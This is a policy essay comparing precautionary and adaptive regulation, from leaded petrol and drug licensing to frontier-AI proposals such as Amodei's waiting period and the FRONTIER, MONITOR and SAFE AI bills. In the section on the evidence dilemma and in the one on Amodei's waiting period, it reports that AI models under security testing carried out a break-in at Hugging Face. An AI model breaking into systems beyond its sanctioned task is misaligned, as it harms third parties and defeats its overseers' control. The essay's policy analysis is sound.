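In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that governments should pay extra to avoid irreversible harm, because keeping a choice open has option value. But he warned that restrictions can be irreversible too, since a company can't recover money it has spent on pollution controls. Irreversibility alone also can't be decisive, because every death is irreversible and governments accept some risk of death in almost everything they permit.

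Sunstein wants governments to take even small probabilities of catastrophe seriously and to count the knock-on effects. A disaster that kills a million people may be more than 1,000 times as bad as one that kills 1,000, because it can also destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. He accepts that maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, can make sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as long as the government considers what it would give up.

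One visitor's brain damage would probably not trigger either of Sunstein's special principles. He would weigh it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so anyone who thinks outsiders deserve more protection than that would have to argue from fairness or consent.

### Rules that plan for their own revision

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. At first, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that can be corrected cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes.

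Leaded petrol illustrates the dilemma and a failed attempt to escape it. In 1924 several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. In 1926 an expert committee told the US Surgeon General that there was no good reason for a ban, but recommended further publicly funded research in case slower harm appeared. Congress did not fund it, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for most of the research. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

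In a survey published in 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that did what the committee had wanted. They found only a handful that both produced new evidence and used it to revise their rules.

The US limit on fine particles in the air is one of the better examples of a rule that adapts. The law requires a review every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set a limit for these particles in 1997, and Congress paid for a large research programme. The EPA tightened the daily limit in 2006 and the annual limit in 2012 and 2024. But the 2006 revision took nine years instead of five. In 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit, so the power to revise a rule can also be used to weaken it.

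Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed adaptive licensing for medicines in 2012. Normally, a drug goes from unavailable to widely available on the day of its approval. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator would first allow the drug for a small group of patients, monitor them closely, and then widen, narrow or end the licence.

Suppose 600 patients have taken a drug and none has suffered liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. A patient with an even chance of dying within a year may reasonably accept that risk, but a patient with mild hay fever should not. The regulator could therefore license the drug for the first kind of patient while it gathers evidence on whether to license it for the second.

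The European Medicines Agency began a pilot of adaptive drug regulation in 2014. Critics feared that companies would sell drugs on weaker evidence and then fail to supply the rest, as often happens after accelerated approval in the United States. They were right to worry, because adaptive regulation merely lowers the standard for approval when companies don't supply the promised evidence.

Someone other than the seller should therefore help pay for the evidence and control how researchers collect it. The rule should also set a date for each review, and permission should lapse unless the regulator renews it, as in Utah's acne pilot. The regulator also needs the legal power and political support to tighten the rule once the product has paying customers.

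### Which rule suits which harm

The following examples use invented numbers for the maintenance agent.

For frequent, small harms, adaptive rules usually do better. Suppose the agent orders 1,000 wrong boiler parts a day, and each costs £40 to send back. Managers notice immediately but take ten days to fix the fault, so it costs £400,000. A working agent saves the managers £200,000 a day, so waiting six months for approval would lose £36 million in savings, as much as 90 such faults would cost. Precaution would be better if small harms built up unnoticed, as lead does in the body, or if they fell on people who had no way to get their money back.

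The choice is closer for a rare fault that kills a few people at a time. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being faulty. A faulty agent would cause two extra deaths a day, while a sound one would save 18 lives a year. The developer could release it to everyone now, or spend 150 days letting it make recommendations while caretakers keep control.

By the earlier formula, a faulty agent would kill 70 people before the fix if 6% of deaths are reported. There is a 20% chance that the agent is faulty, so releasing it would cause an average of 14 deaths. Waiting would cause an average of about six, because there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound and would have saved about seven people in that time. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

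| Assumption | Average deaths from waiting | Average deaths from releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 14 |
| Every death leads to a report | 6 | 5 |
| The 150-day test misses half of all faulty agents | 13 | 14 |
| A sound agent would save 60 lives a year | 20 | 14 |

So precaution does better here only if the test works, reporting is poor and the agent would not save many lives. Releasing the agent to 1% of buildings, with every death reported, would lose between six and seven lives on average, about as many as waiting, and nearly all of that loss would come from the delay in helping everyone else. Unlike a test of recommendations, a limited release may kill people who never agreed to take part.

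Adaptive rules do worst when the harm may have no limit. Suppose each new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation, and developers release six models a year. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 11%, and no regulator could revise the rule afterwards. If stricter tests before release cut the risk to one in 100,000 per model, the chance over 20 years would be about 0.1%.

This conclusion would change if smaller accidents reliably came before the catastrophe, because a regulator could learn from them. It would also change if restriction made the catastrophe more likely. For example, if careful developers paused and a careless one took the lead, with each of its models carrying a one in 200 risk, each release would be five times as dangerous as before.

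A government can apply different rules to different parts of one product. It could let the agent order boiler parts from the first day and correct mistakes as they appear, but bar it from controlling carbon monoxide alarms until it passes an independent test.

### Acting on incomplete evidence about AI

The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before society is ready for it.

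The dilemma is less severe if evidence can include more than observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends also using simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. It also recommends that governments plan to update the thresholds that determine which developers a rule covers, and to replace the metric a threshold uses if it stops being useful.

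But regulators may not know how to interpret such evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in this field and notes that developers' new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. That is a strong argument against fixing detailed technical rules for ten years, but a weaker one against requiring approval, since a regulator can refuse a product on the grounds that nobody can yet tell whether it is safe.

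In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to respond. They would prepare for many possible problems by improving defences, gathering evidence and making institutions better at responding. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may build powerful AI because these would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

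The incidents of 2026 only partly support them. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption by other businesses gave the victim no extra time. But if basic security precautions would have prevented much of the harm, as many experts think, the case for better defences is stronger.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains why restricting AI systems may become less effective. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government would have to supervise ever smaller developers to keep a given ability from becoming widely available.

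They therefore recommend also changing the society that the AI enters. People can avoid a harmful use by making it difficult or costly, defend against it so that it does less initial damage, or remedy the effects afterwards. A landlord could avoid the danger from the maintenance agent by keeping the alarms out of its reach. A visitor could defend herself with a portable alarm. An automatic call to the ambulance service would be a remedy if the ambulance arrived before the gas had damaged her brain.

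Remedies do little against irreversible harm, so most of the protection has to come from avoidance and defence, which take time to put in place. Adaptation can therefore be a reason to restrict a model temporarily, as well as an alternative to restricting it. If hospitals need a year to repair the security flaws that a new model could exploit, holding the model back for that year would protect their patients, provided the hospitals make the repairs in that time.

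### Amodei's waiting period

By late 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies were asking for precautionary rules themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks that it would not work, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely.

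Amodei's outline includes a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building one successor after another without people understanding or controlling the process.

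This combines the two approaches. The wait is precautionary because it applies even when nobody has evidence against the particular model, and it is adaptive because the agency can change its length as it learns more. But it restricts only the use of models for AI research, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out by models undergoing security tests.

The wait would also slow progress less than its length might suggest, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months in total. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all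 office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Gould and Bostock put the resulting delay at 37 days. Lifland is less dismissive and sees some value in practising the method.

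Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and doubts that the American lead over China is nearly that long. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a few months will achieve little, and the argument from ruin supports a pause. But the same argument could count against a pause that would mainly help a less careful country.

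OpenAI's leaders also moved towards precaution. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. For the most powerful systems, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread statement does.

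### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which a company with one family of models and billions in revenue can easily absorb. Sacks argues that such rules can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

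His point about costs is a good reason to exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, but not to exempt the largest companies from outside checks. The danger can also be real even if a company stands to benefit from a rule. But VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards, so an exemption based on size would need regular review.

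In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said developers are responsible for safety and that fears about AI were becoming "a panic". The company that profits from a release would then also decide whether it is safe enough, and even an honest developer can give too little weight to harm to strangers.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

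The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One cosponsor, Scott Peters, welcomed it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

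Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is the only one of the three proposals that currently has bipartisan support.

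| Proposal | Decisions before release | Decisions after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | The company assesses the risk, outsiders test the model, and the government can block training or release | The company discloses serious incidents |
| Sacks's position | The company decides | The company stays responsible for safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developers report to the government, which can block dangerous models |
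| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, and the government must approve it | The government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company test the model, even before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The Secretary can issue emergency orders to halt, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |

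The SAFE AI Act best fits the incidents of 2026, because its tests would come before a company's own staff use a model. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The liability rule might help someone like the woman in the flat, if the maintenance agent ran on a model that the law covers. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, developers could release many more models before the tests began.

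A rule aimed at catastrophes can leave individual victims unprotected. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) set the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An agent that injured two people every night in separate buildings would never reach that threshold.

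Two narrower bills would supply some of what adaptive regulation needs. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to report incidents, preserve the records and be able to shut their systems down (Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). Neither bill would determine whether a model is safe enough to release, but the evidence they produce would help a regulator make that decision.

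Any approval system also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new frontier model. Because there are only about five frontier companies to examine, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, provided Congress funds them. If it doesn't, the regulator will have to either delay models it hasn't had time to examine or allow their release without examining them.
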